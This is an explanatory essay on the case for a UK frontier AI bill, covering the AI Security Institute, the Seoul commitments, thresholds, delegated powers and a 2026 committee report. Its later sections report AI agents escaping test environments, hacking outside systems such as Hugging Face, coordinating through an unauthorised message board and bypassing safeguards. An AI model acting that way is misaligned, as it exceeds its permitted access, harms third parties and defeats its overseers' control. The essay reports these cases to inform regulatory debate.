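# A UK frontier AI bill: scope, the role of the AI Security Institute, and domestic law versus international rules

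## Why Britain has an AI testing institute but no frontier AI law

The United Kingdom's public AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the world's most capable AI models, often before their developers release them, but no UK law requires developers to hand models over. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023. "Frontier AI", which no UK statute defines, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Labour promised binding rules for those companies before winning the July 2024 general election, but as of December 2026 there is still no bill.

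### Regulating uses, sector by sector

Britain regulates AI mostly by regulating how people use it. An insurer that sets its prices with an AI model has to comply with data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces, equality law, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees, and the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority. All three bodies existed before ChatGPT. The thinking is that each knows its own field better than a new AI regulator would.

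*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the research group GovAI, traces this preference to parliamentary reports from 2016 and 2018. In those reports, parliamentarians worried about bias and manipulation and thought existing rules would mostly be enough. By July 2022, ministers had made this preference policy, saying they would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

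*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 29 March 2023, set out the government's approach most fully. It was a white paper, a document in which ministers set out policy, often ahead of legislation. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest a decision and get redress. It created no new regulator and gave the principles no legal force. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, but kept open the option of never doing so. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, explained the reasoning by saying that asking a chatbot to summarise a long article carries a very different risk from asking the same model for medical advice.

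Critics objected to the plan immediately. In the BBC article *UK rules out new AI regulator*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said the plan had "significant gaps" because it put no new legal obligations on regulators, developers or users.

Regulators have still acted under this approach. By February 2024, when the UK government published its response to the consultation on the white paper, the Information Commissioner's Office had updated its guidance on AI and personal data to cover fairness, and had issued enforcement notices. The Competition and Markets Authority had reviewed the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reviewed the whole arrangement and concluded in *We must fundamentally change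 the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that the sectoral approach was the right one.

No British regulator is responsible for judging whether a developer should have released an AI model that belongs to no particular sector. Suppose a new model gives a novice real help with breaking into computer networks. The financial regulator can tell banks how to use the model, and the data regulator can object if it leaks personal information, but neither can judge whether it should have been released. In the 2023 white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". The department suggested a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but concluded that acting on such models would be premature.

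Regulators usually step in at the point of use, but the law firm A&O Shearman highlighted the government's admission, in its February 2024 response, that organisations using these models may not be best placed to understand or reduce the risks. A hospital can decide not to use a model in patient care, but it can't change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, the developer can do both. Medicines law works at several levels: a company has to show that a drug is safe enough to sell, and then a doctor has to prescribe it properly. British AI policy regulates how models are used but doesn't require developers to show that a model is safe enough to release.

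### How Britain makes a law

A bill is a proposed law. In each House of Parliament it gets a formal first reading, a debate on its principle (the second reading), a line-by-line examination in committee, a report stage where further changes can be made, and a third reading. Once the Commons and the Lords agree on the same text, the King gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act. A contested bill can take a year or more. Ministers can also add new provisions to a bill that is already under way. In October 2026 they moved to add powers concerning AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services.

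Most bills that succeed come from the government, because it controls most of the time in the House of Commons. The government announces its programme in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of each parliamentary session. Ministers can also introduce a bill that the speech left out, but such a bill has no reserved place in that programme, so people who follow AI policy read the speech closely.

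Acts of Parliament are primary legislation. An Act often gives ministers the power to fill in details later, and the rules they make under that power are secondary legislation. Parliament can reject those rules but can almost never amend them. An Act could place duties on "frontier developers" of AI and leave it to secondary legislation to set how powerful a model must be before the duties apply. Ministers could then change the threshold as the technology changed, but Parliament would examine it much less thoroughly than it would a clause in a bill.

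An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. These bills seldom pass without government support, but they are useful for putting a detailed proposal on the record. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill this way in November 2023. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, it would have created a separate AI regulator and required organisations that develop or use AI to have an AI officer. The bill lapsed when Parliament closed for the 2024 election.

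*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator. The committee is the most important select committee for this subject, and has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Select committees are small cross-party groups of MPs who examine a department's work, take evidence and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply but is free to disagree.

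AISI is part of a government department, so ministers can rename it, move it or close it without asking Parliament. It is not an arm's-length body like the Environment Agency, which a department funds but ministers do not run from day to day. Putting AISI on a statutory footing would mean writing its existence, duties or powers into an Act, after which ministers alone could not take them away.

### The Conservatives build an institute and put off a law

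The white paper came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. Within weeks, the paper's restraint looked dated to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed a public statement that month ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 12 June he announced that the three companies would give Britain early access to their models. The magazine Dazed thought this was a bit of a U-turn.

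Earlier in the year, Sunak's government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, mainly to build up British capability. He now turned it towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI had 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union. At the same time the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Ritchie and colleagues describe as the first government body of its kind in the world.

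Sunak argued that Britain needed the institute because only the developers were testing these models, and the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". In the same speech he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would therefore start with testing and legislate later, if at all. An institute was also much easier to create than a law. A prime minister can set up a testing unit inside a department with money and people willing to work there, while a law needs months of parliamentary time, a definition of what it covers, and a government willing to fall out with some of the richest companies in the world.

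Labour was then in opposition, and its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave national security risks and then declined to act on them.

The Conservatives did move slightly towards regulation. In a statement of 6 February 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), ministers asked regulators to publish their approaches to AI by April. The government's consultation response, published the same day, went further than the white paper but did not propose a bill. Computer Weekly reported that the government set out its "initial thinking" on binding requirements for developers of the most advanced systems, and accepted that countries would want binding measures if AI kept improving exponentially and voluntary measures proved too weak for the risk. Three months later, at a second summit in Seoul, the leading developers made voluntary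 safety commitments, which remain the closest thing Britain has to rules for frontier models.

By then the voluntary system had shown its first weakness. The MPs who approved of the sectoral approach in May 2024 also found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was meant to be its main job. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

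### Labour promises a bill and keeps postponing it

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July, two weeks after the election, was vaguer, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, noted that this was not an explicit promise of a bill. The law firm Taylor Wessing observed in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* that the background notes published with the speech did not list one either.

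Kyle, now technology secretary, made the promise firmer again in November 2024. He told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within the next year to make the developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body independent of ministers. This is the most specific version of the bill that any minister has publicly committed to.

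From then on the commitment weakened. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI, and Keir Starmer introduced it by promising to "test AI long before we regulate". In February the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Donald Trump had just returned to the White House, and some American conservatives had come to distrust the phrase "AI safety". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the new name was perhaps meant to align with Washington, and they add that the institute's fundamental objectives stayed the same.

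Lawyers had expected the bill in March 2025, according to Chambers and Partners' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel*, but then had to tell their clients to wait until at least the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety. That was a much larger task than writing rules for a handful of companies, and it drew the bill into the long dispute between AI developers and the creative industries. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September.

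One possible reason the government hesitated, according to Ritchie and colleagues, is that it feared driving away investment, especially American investment, from companies that can easily go elsewhere. Kyle's own words fit this explanation. He described himself as probably the first holder of his office to deal with companies "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation", and recommended humility and "statecraft" in handling them. His tone had changed considerably since he mocked Sunak a year or so earlier.

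On 13 May 2026 the King announced 37 bills, by the count in Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but no AI bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous because the government had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation. Several bills on other subjects did contain measures affecting AI, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

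The government had also been working on making testing before release compulsory, but The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that this work had lapsed in the last months of Starmer's premiership.

### Who is responsible for AI now

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. The next day he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in February 2023 and which had been responsible for AISI, the white paper and every plan for an AI bill. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where its responsibilities went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, works alongside the prime minister's staff. Science and innovation went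 to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. Online safety went to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reports that the culture department also regained the word "digital" in its title.

The Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, seems to work across two of these departments. The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly issued his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

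Opinion on the break-up was sharply divided, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Greg Clark, a former science minister, welcomed the merger of science with business, and supporters complained that the old department had focused too much on AI. Technology firms replied that they had lost their single point of contact, that AI policy would be hard to coordinate across three departments, and that the reshuffle would distract officials for at least a year. An earlier business department had taken two years to work normally after its own reorganisation.

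The new division of departments is awkward for anyone who wants a frontier AI law. The department that would have written the bill no longer exists. AISI, which has the technical knowledge, answers to the Cabinet Office, while Reynolds, the minister who speaks for business and for the economic objections to a law, runs a different department. Parliamentary scrutiny is also slightly misaligned, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published the most detailed recent report on AISI's limits, exists to examine Reynolds's department rather than the Cabinet Office. But AISI is now closer to the prime minister than it has been since Sunak held the office, and if Burnham wanted a bill, the split between departments would not stop him.

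### What AISI does

AISI's founding mission, according to IAPP, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden AI advances. It does this by testing models. Its staff, many of them recruited from the leading AI companies, check whether a model can do dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or answering the questions that would stall someone trying to make a biological weapon. They also attack the model's safeguards to measure how much effort it takes to make it do what its developer has trained it to refuse. When the developer agrees, they test the model before release, so that the company can fix the problems they find. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before those systems reached critical infrastructure.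 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who is not a neutral source but whose company has to work with the testers, has said that AISI "moves as quickly as a tech startup".

AISI also does research and advises government. It studies how to keep advanced models under control, funds outside researchers to do the same, and publishes findings and tools, including Inspect, free software for testing models. It briefs ministers and the security services on what the newest models can do. It has also supported the international scientific report on AI safety, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and draws on more than 100 experts. Developers work with AISI voluntarily, and it has no power to order a company to do anything.

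### Four positions on what should come next

Supporters of a narrow bill want legal duties for frontier developers alone, and only for risks to public safety. Others want a regulator that can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or make it withdraw one. Some campaigners and parliamentarians think both proposals are too small, and want either a broad law on the harms of AI across society or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government opposes a general AI law for Britain. Reynolds rejected the idea of a new AI law in December 2026, saying it was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026).

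## The case for a narrow bill on a few developers

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes the fullest argument for a narrow bill, one confined to frontier developers and public safety. The think tank published this position paper in September 2024, while officials were drafting a bill. It supported the two steps that Kyle would publicly promise that November, binding commitments and an arm's-length AISI, and tried to work out what they would involve.

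Two of the six authors, Jakob Mökander and Marie Teo, worked for the institute. Helen Margetts, Robert Trager and Keegan McBride were academics at Oxford, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had been a senior adviser to the technology secretary. Four of the nine outside contributors worked for AI companies: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI. The bill would probably have imposed duties on Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The other five contributors, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, came from universities and research groups.

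Neither the authors nor the contributors endorsed every point in the paper, and parts of it read like a compromise. One chapter calls for binding duties on developers to manage risks and report on them. Another cites American inaction as a reason to regulate how people use AI models but not, for now, the models themselves.

### Why only a few developers

The authors accepted Britain's sectoral approach and thought existing regulators mainly needed more money, technical staff and, in some cases, powers. They saw a gap in the oversight of general-purpose models, which fall under no single regulator, because the government had no tools to identify, assess or manage the risks these models pose to public safety. A bill limited to this gap would complement the existing regulators' work.

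Testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and reporting on it to the government all cost money. A company that spends billions on developing models can afford this, but most university laboratories and start-ups can't. The authors therefore wanted to exempt developers with few resources, at least at first, also because they doubted that the government could police such a widespread technology and didn't want to hold back small firms. They thought ministers would need strong evidence before restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they believed open release had so far done more good than harm.

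They saw the bill mainly as a way for the state to learn. They judged that the risks from 2024's models were too limited to justify a restrictive law, but nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. They thought a first law should make developers disclose what their models can and can't do, advance the science of testing them, and leave the government better prepared to regulate later. It should also cover monitoring and incident reporting after release, because many risks depend on who is using a model and what they have connected it to. This approach is sensible if the dangers arrive slowly enough for the state to learn about them first.

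Ritchie and colleagues added another reason in 2025, which they admitted was more speculative. If most of the economy comes to depend on a few models, a fault in one could appear across the economy at once. Governments regulate the largest banks directly for much the same reason.

The 2024 paper supported a narrow bill only alongside more money for existing regulators in the next Budget and a published timetable for dealing with other AI risks during the same parliament. By its figures, the government had given £10 million to prepare regulators for AI and £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade. Some uses of AI, such as educational technology, had no regulator, and misinformation cut across several regulators' fields. The paper also preferred the name "frontier-AI safety bill" or "AISI bill", because "AI bill" would suggest that Parliament had dealt with AI in general.

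The argument for a narrow bill depends on other bodies dealing with the harms it leaves out, such as discrimination and misinformation. If those bodies can't afford the staff, a narrow bill leaves those harms roughly as they were, and the case for a broader law is much stronger.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The voluntary commitments that ministers wanted to make binding date from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit in France. The text, which an online archive of AI policy reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises. The companies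 said they would:

1. Assess the risks of a model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes.
3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within those thresholds, including security for the trained parameters of unreleased models.
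4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, they will not develop or release the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do these things, and take account of new science and standards.
6. Keep the first five promises, by making particular people responsible and giving them enough resources.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, except where this would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information, and share further detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
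8. Explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and whether they follow them.

The promise not to release a model is strongly worded, but the company sets the threshold, tests its own model against it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach later, provided it explains the change publicly.

The text defines "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the original sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain; Google DeepMind is in London, but its parent company signed. So the British government, which co-hosted the summit, has no special place in any of the eight promises, and none of them gives AISI a right to examine a model. Copying the Seoul text into an Act would leave the institute as dependent on the companies' goodwill as it is now.

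Peter Kyle's plan went further than the Seoul text. According to Tech Monitor, the technology secretary also wanted to give legal force to the separate agreements under which companies let governments test models before release. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney quotes him as wanting to require the companies to release their safety data.

Many developers have at least written safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores those of twelve developers on 65 criteria. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared several of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they set conditions for halting development or release when safeguards fall short. This helps the case for a narrow bill, because a law could build on work that companies have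 already done.

### Turning a promise into a duty

Developers have promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to say what happens if a model passes them. A court would find it very hard to apply a simple statutory version of this commitment, such as "A frontier developer must set thresholds for intolerable risk and must not release a model that exceeds them."

The Act, or rules under it, would first have to define the harm, because the Seoul text refers to "severe" risks but does not define "severe". A bill might specify help with weapons that could kill many people, or with attacks on essential services such as power and water. It would also need to specify what the threshold measures. This could be a capability, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, or an estimate of risk, such as the yearly chance that the model contributes to an attack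 that kills a thousand people. The Seoul text allows either. The estimate is closer to what the public cares about, but testers can check a capability much more easily.

Companies' existing wording would also need work before it could go into a statute. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model "medium" risk if, among other things, it gave experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI's staff can decide what "meaningfully" means, but if a statute used the word, lawyers would argue over it, including whether the comparison was with a search engine, a textbook or last year's model.

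Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If the developer does, the law punishes caution, because a company could breach a strict threshold but would probably never breach a lax one. If the state does, it needs knowledge that, according to the 2024 paper, it lacked. Shared thresholds would have eased the problem, and 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Ada Lovelace Institute later made the question of who decides what "safe AI" means one of its five tests for a British bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). A workable compromise might be for the developer to propose a threshold and a public body to accept or reject it.

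Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, unless its safeguards reliably block such help. The company's tests show that the model has the knowledge and that the safeguards hold, so it releases the model. AISI's testers then get past the safeguards after six hours of trying. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on how Parliament wrote the duty. If the Act requires reasonable steps, the company will show that it tested carefully and did what its competitors do, and it may well win. If the Act requires the safeguards to hold, the company is in breach, and so is almost any developer whose model a determined expert can trick.

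The 2024 paper proposed that AISI monitor compliance and publish its findings, but have no enforcement role. Until a regulator existed, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards to keep politics out of the decision. Possible penalties included fines, criminal sanctions, a delay to the release, and loss of government contracts or of access to resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. The paper expressed little optimism about these penalties, arguing that fines had limited effect on companies' behaviour and that Britain alone would struggle to block a release worldwide. It still recommended including some enforcement powers in the bill, to show developers that compliance mattered and to prepare for stronger rules.

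The easiest duties to enforce are procedural: publishing a threshold, testing the model before release, giving the results to AISI, and following the published plan if the model fails. An official can check whether a company did these things without first deciding how dangerous the model is. The Tony Blair Institute paper recommends starting with these duties. It also warns ministers against copying the Seoul promises into an Act, since not all of them translate easily into law.

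### Leaving the detail to ministers

The proposal would keep most of these definitions out of the Act. Departments, regulators and expert bodies would set the rules on thresholds, testing methods, access to models and the format of reports, and could revise them as the technology changed. This approach was based on the law on self-driving cars.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads must be safer with them than without them. The Act leaves the details to the statement. The minister has to consult the industry, road users and safety groups, and the first version takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Until Parliament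 approves a statement, the minister can't authorise any vehicle as self-driving.

The statement is only one of the bill's 35 delegated powers listed in the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Bill* notes. Ministers said they needed so many because the industry was technical and changing quickly. According to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, even the size of fines was better left to secondary legislation.

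The Act has two weaknesses as a model for AI, one of which is slow implementation. In February 2024 the government planned to put the statement before Parliament by 2025. Instead, the Department for Transport spent the summer of 2025 collecting evidence and published a draft for consultation only in June 2026, in *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Details of the authorisation process were still to come. Delegation made the Act quicker to pass, but the hard decisions took just as long afterwards. A frontier AI Act designed the same way could have been law for two years without a threshold.

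The other weakness is that frontier AI has no equivalent of the "careful and competent driver" standard. Everyone has some idea of what good driving looks like, so Parliament could write that standard in a few words without spelling out the rest. It could also draw on four years of work by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, which held three rounds of consultation and more than 350 meetings and made 75 recommendations. Even so, in one consultation 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it. On frontier AI, Olney complained in September 2025 that ministers had not begun the consultation Kyle had promised over a year before.

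A bill that leaves most of its content to ministers is also open to a constitutional objection. Parliament has so little control over secondary legislation that MPs and peers would be voting for a law without knowing what it will do. *Democracy Denied?* (2021), a report by the House of Lords committee that checks bills for this problem, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, calls such bills "skeleton" legislation. It argues that even an emergency rarely justifies one and that "the principal aspects of policy should be on the face of a bill". The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, notes that the committee dismissed a 2018 bill on haulage permits as "more of a mission statement than legislation".

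The committee accepts that ministers need some delegated powers. Under its principle, they could update a testing method or a number, but could not decide later which companies the law covers, what those companies must do or what happens if they refuse, because those choices are the policy. Its members were also wary of ministers using delegated powers to pass law-making on to other bodies, which could happen if AISI wrote binding thresholds. A narrow bill could address most of these concerns by naming the kinds of developer and harm it covers, stating a standard, setting maximum penalties and requiring Parliament to approve the first set of rules. This would be less flexible than the proposal in the 2024 paper, and ministers would have to settle several of the arguments above before introducing the bill.

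Ministers want to add AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, has already objected that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

### Later proposals and newer evidence

By July 2025, when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman published their history of British AI policy, the proposal for a narrow bill had grown to include a regulator. They proposed three duties for frontier developers. Companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society by developing or releasing their systems, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models. The law would set the outcomes and let developers decide how to achieve them. The duties would stay close to the Seoul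 commitments and to European rules that companies already had to meet, so that companies would be less likely to leave Britain.

An independent regulator would enforce these duties and adapt the rules as the technology changed, with AISI as a separate source of expertise. Anderljung had contributed to a 2024 paper which said that a regulator might eventually be necessary, but perhaps not soon. The main change since then was in the models. Ritchie and colleagues wrote that the models of early 2024 had seemed unlikely to add much to the risk of cyber or biological attacks, but that those of 2025 looked more worrying. Studies had found that GPT-4-generation models from 2023 could slightly help a lay person carry out a biological attack but did not help an expert. OpenAI rated its later models o1 and o3 as medium risk in this area.

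As well as a frontier regulator, Ritchie and colleagues wanted to update the law on copyright, discrimination and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), and to consider tighter controls on ordering synthetic DNA. The DNA proposal responds to the risk that specialised biological models could help someone design a dangerous virus. Many of these models are free to download, and a law limited to general-purpose models or to the big chatbot developers wouldn't cover them.

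In September 2025 researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another think tank with a contributor to the 2024 paper, called the existing voluntary safeguards "imperfect and fragile" in *Preparing for AI emergencies*, according to Whittaker. They also warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. TIME reported that they proposed giving officials the power to make companies hand over information and to restrict public access to a model during an emergency. The campaign group ControlAI also wants a law on frontier models, but with AISI as the regulator that enforces it.

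By the end of 2026 several of the 2024 paper's premises were out of date, most importantly that current risks were low. In its November 2026 report the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. It noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) lists reports of agents from American frontier companies attacking, or trying to attack, government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

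American inaction is no longer much of an argument against a UK bill either. In the first days of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security, two members of Congress from opposite parties circulated a draft Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A draft bill and a company's blueprint are far from binding law, but a British minister could no longer say that Washington was doing nothing comparable. The timing recommended in the 2024 paper has also passed. The paper advised ministers not to rush and suggested early 2025 as the ideal time to introduce the bill, so that it could influence the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

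This does little to weaken the case for covering only a few developers, because the agents in Breese's list came from the kind of company that a narrow bill would cover. The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that a first law should mainly gather knowledge, since that idea assumed there would be time to learn before anything serious happened. Even in 2024 the authors wrote that the government would need some means of intervening if the risk of harm became high enough. They called for a rigorous debate about what those means should be, but didn't settle it themselves.

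## The case for a regulator that can stop a model

The Tony Blair Institute left open how a government should intervene if frontier AI became dangerous enough. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, addresses that question. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, one of which is that nobody in government has the power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. Filling all ten would create something close to a full regulator, though campaigners and researchers disagree about whether AISI or a separate body should do the job.

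The committee agreed the report on 10 November, four weeks after it opened its inquiry. Select committees usually take longer, but this one hurried because of events over the summer.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the case on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what developers have to report after such an incident, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

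Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

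Ministers accepted that these cases followed a pattern, which Narayan described to the Commons in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or a description of its environment, and left it to work for hours or days. The agent then did things they had not anticipated. AISI had reported an incident of its own, so the problem wasn't confined to companies rushing to release products. Narayan added that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even at the five-month rate, task length would grow more than fivefold in the year that a contested bill can easily take to pass.

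The developers' incidents all happened during tests, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered them. They are weaker evidence that companies hide things, since the companies disclosed them without any British law requiring it, and defenders of the voluntary system can fairly point to that. But outsiders cannot know whether there were others, and a company has most reason to keep quiet about the worst ones.

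MPs were also concerned about misuse. The committee cited a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, that rogue actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the three panels that gave evidence to the committee on 13 October. The first was made up of four AI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both left OpenAI. The second had representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, who had contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper while at Microsoft. The third panel was made up of officials. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said the next day in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*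 (2026) that the companies were in "disarray" over what the rules should be, and that senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

### Deciding how much risk is too much

The committee's list starts with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of the risk thresholds a model must not cross. Each developer now sets its own. The committee wants the government to set these, with advice from researchers, universities and industry, and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

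Witnesses gave MPs reason to distrust the AI companies' own limits. In *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Koopman (2026) reports that Kokotajlo called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high", and that MPs heard about an Anthropic employee contemplating a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. British law does not settle whether five per cent is too high. For industrial sites, by contrast, the Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a member of the public should have to bear.

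Engineers can apply a figure like that to a chemical plant because they know how often valves and pipes fail, but nobody has comparable data for frontier AI. Gioino reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was when New York City councillors questioned them on 5 October. This is another reason for ministers to set limits on what a model can do, which testers can check, rather than on the probability of a disaster.

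### Seeing the model and checking the claims

Testers also lack a statutory power to examine models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe AISI's voluntary access as under threat and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The case for compulsion therefore rests more on the risk that AISI will lose useful access than on past failures, although MPs did find gaps in access in 2024.

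A law would have to define "access", because a bare right to it might give testers only the chat window that the public uses. Testers limited to that window will learn much less than testers who can switch off the safeguards, read the model's working and look at records of how staff use it inside the company.

The committee also complains that nobody independent has to verify what a developer says about safety. As a rough comparison, a company writes its own accounts, but the law requires an auditor and entitles the auditor to see the books. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair published an exchange from 30 November in which he told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since details of safeguards can help people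 defeat them, but readers of a redacted report have to take the company's word for what is missing. A law could let an accredited verifier see everything and publish only what is safe to publish.

### Inside the company, and on the way out

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. The committee says the controls on this internal use, on training and on containment are insufficient. Containment means the measures that keep a model inside the systems where its developer put it. The committee wants containment to be enforceable, and the summer's incidents are most relevant to this part of its report.

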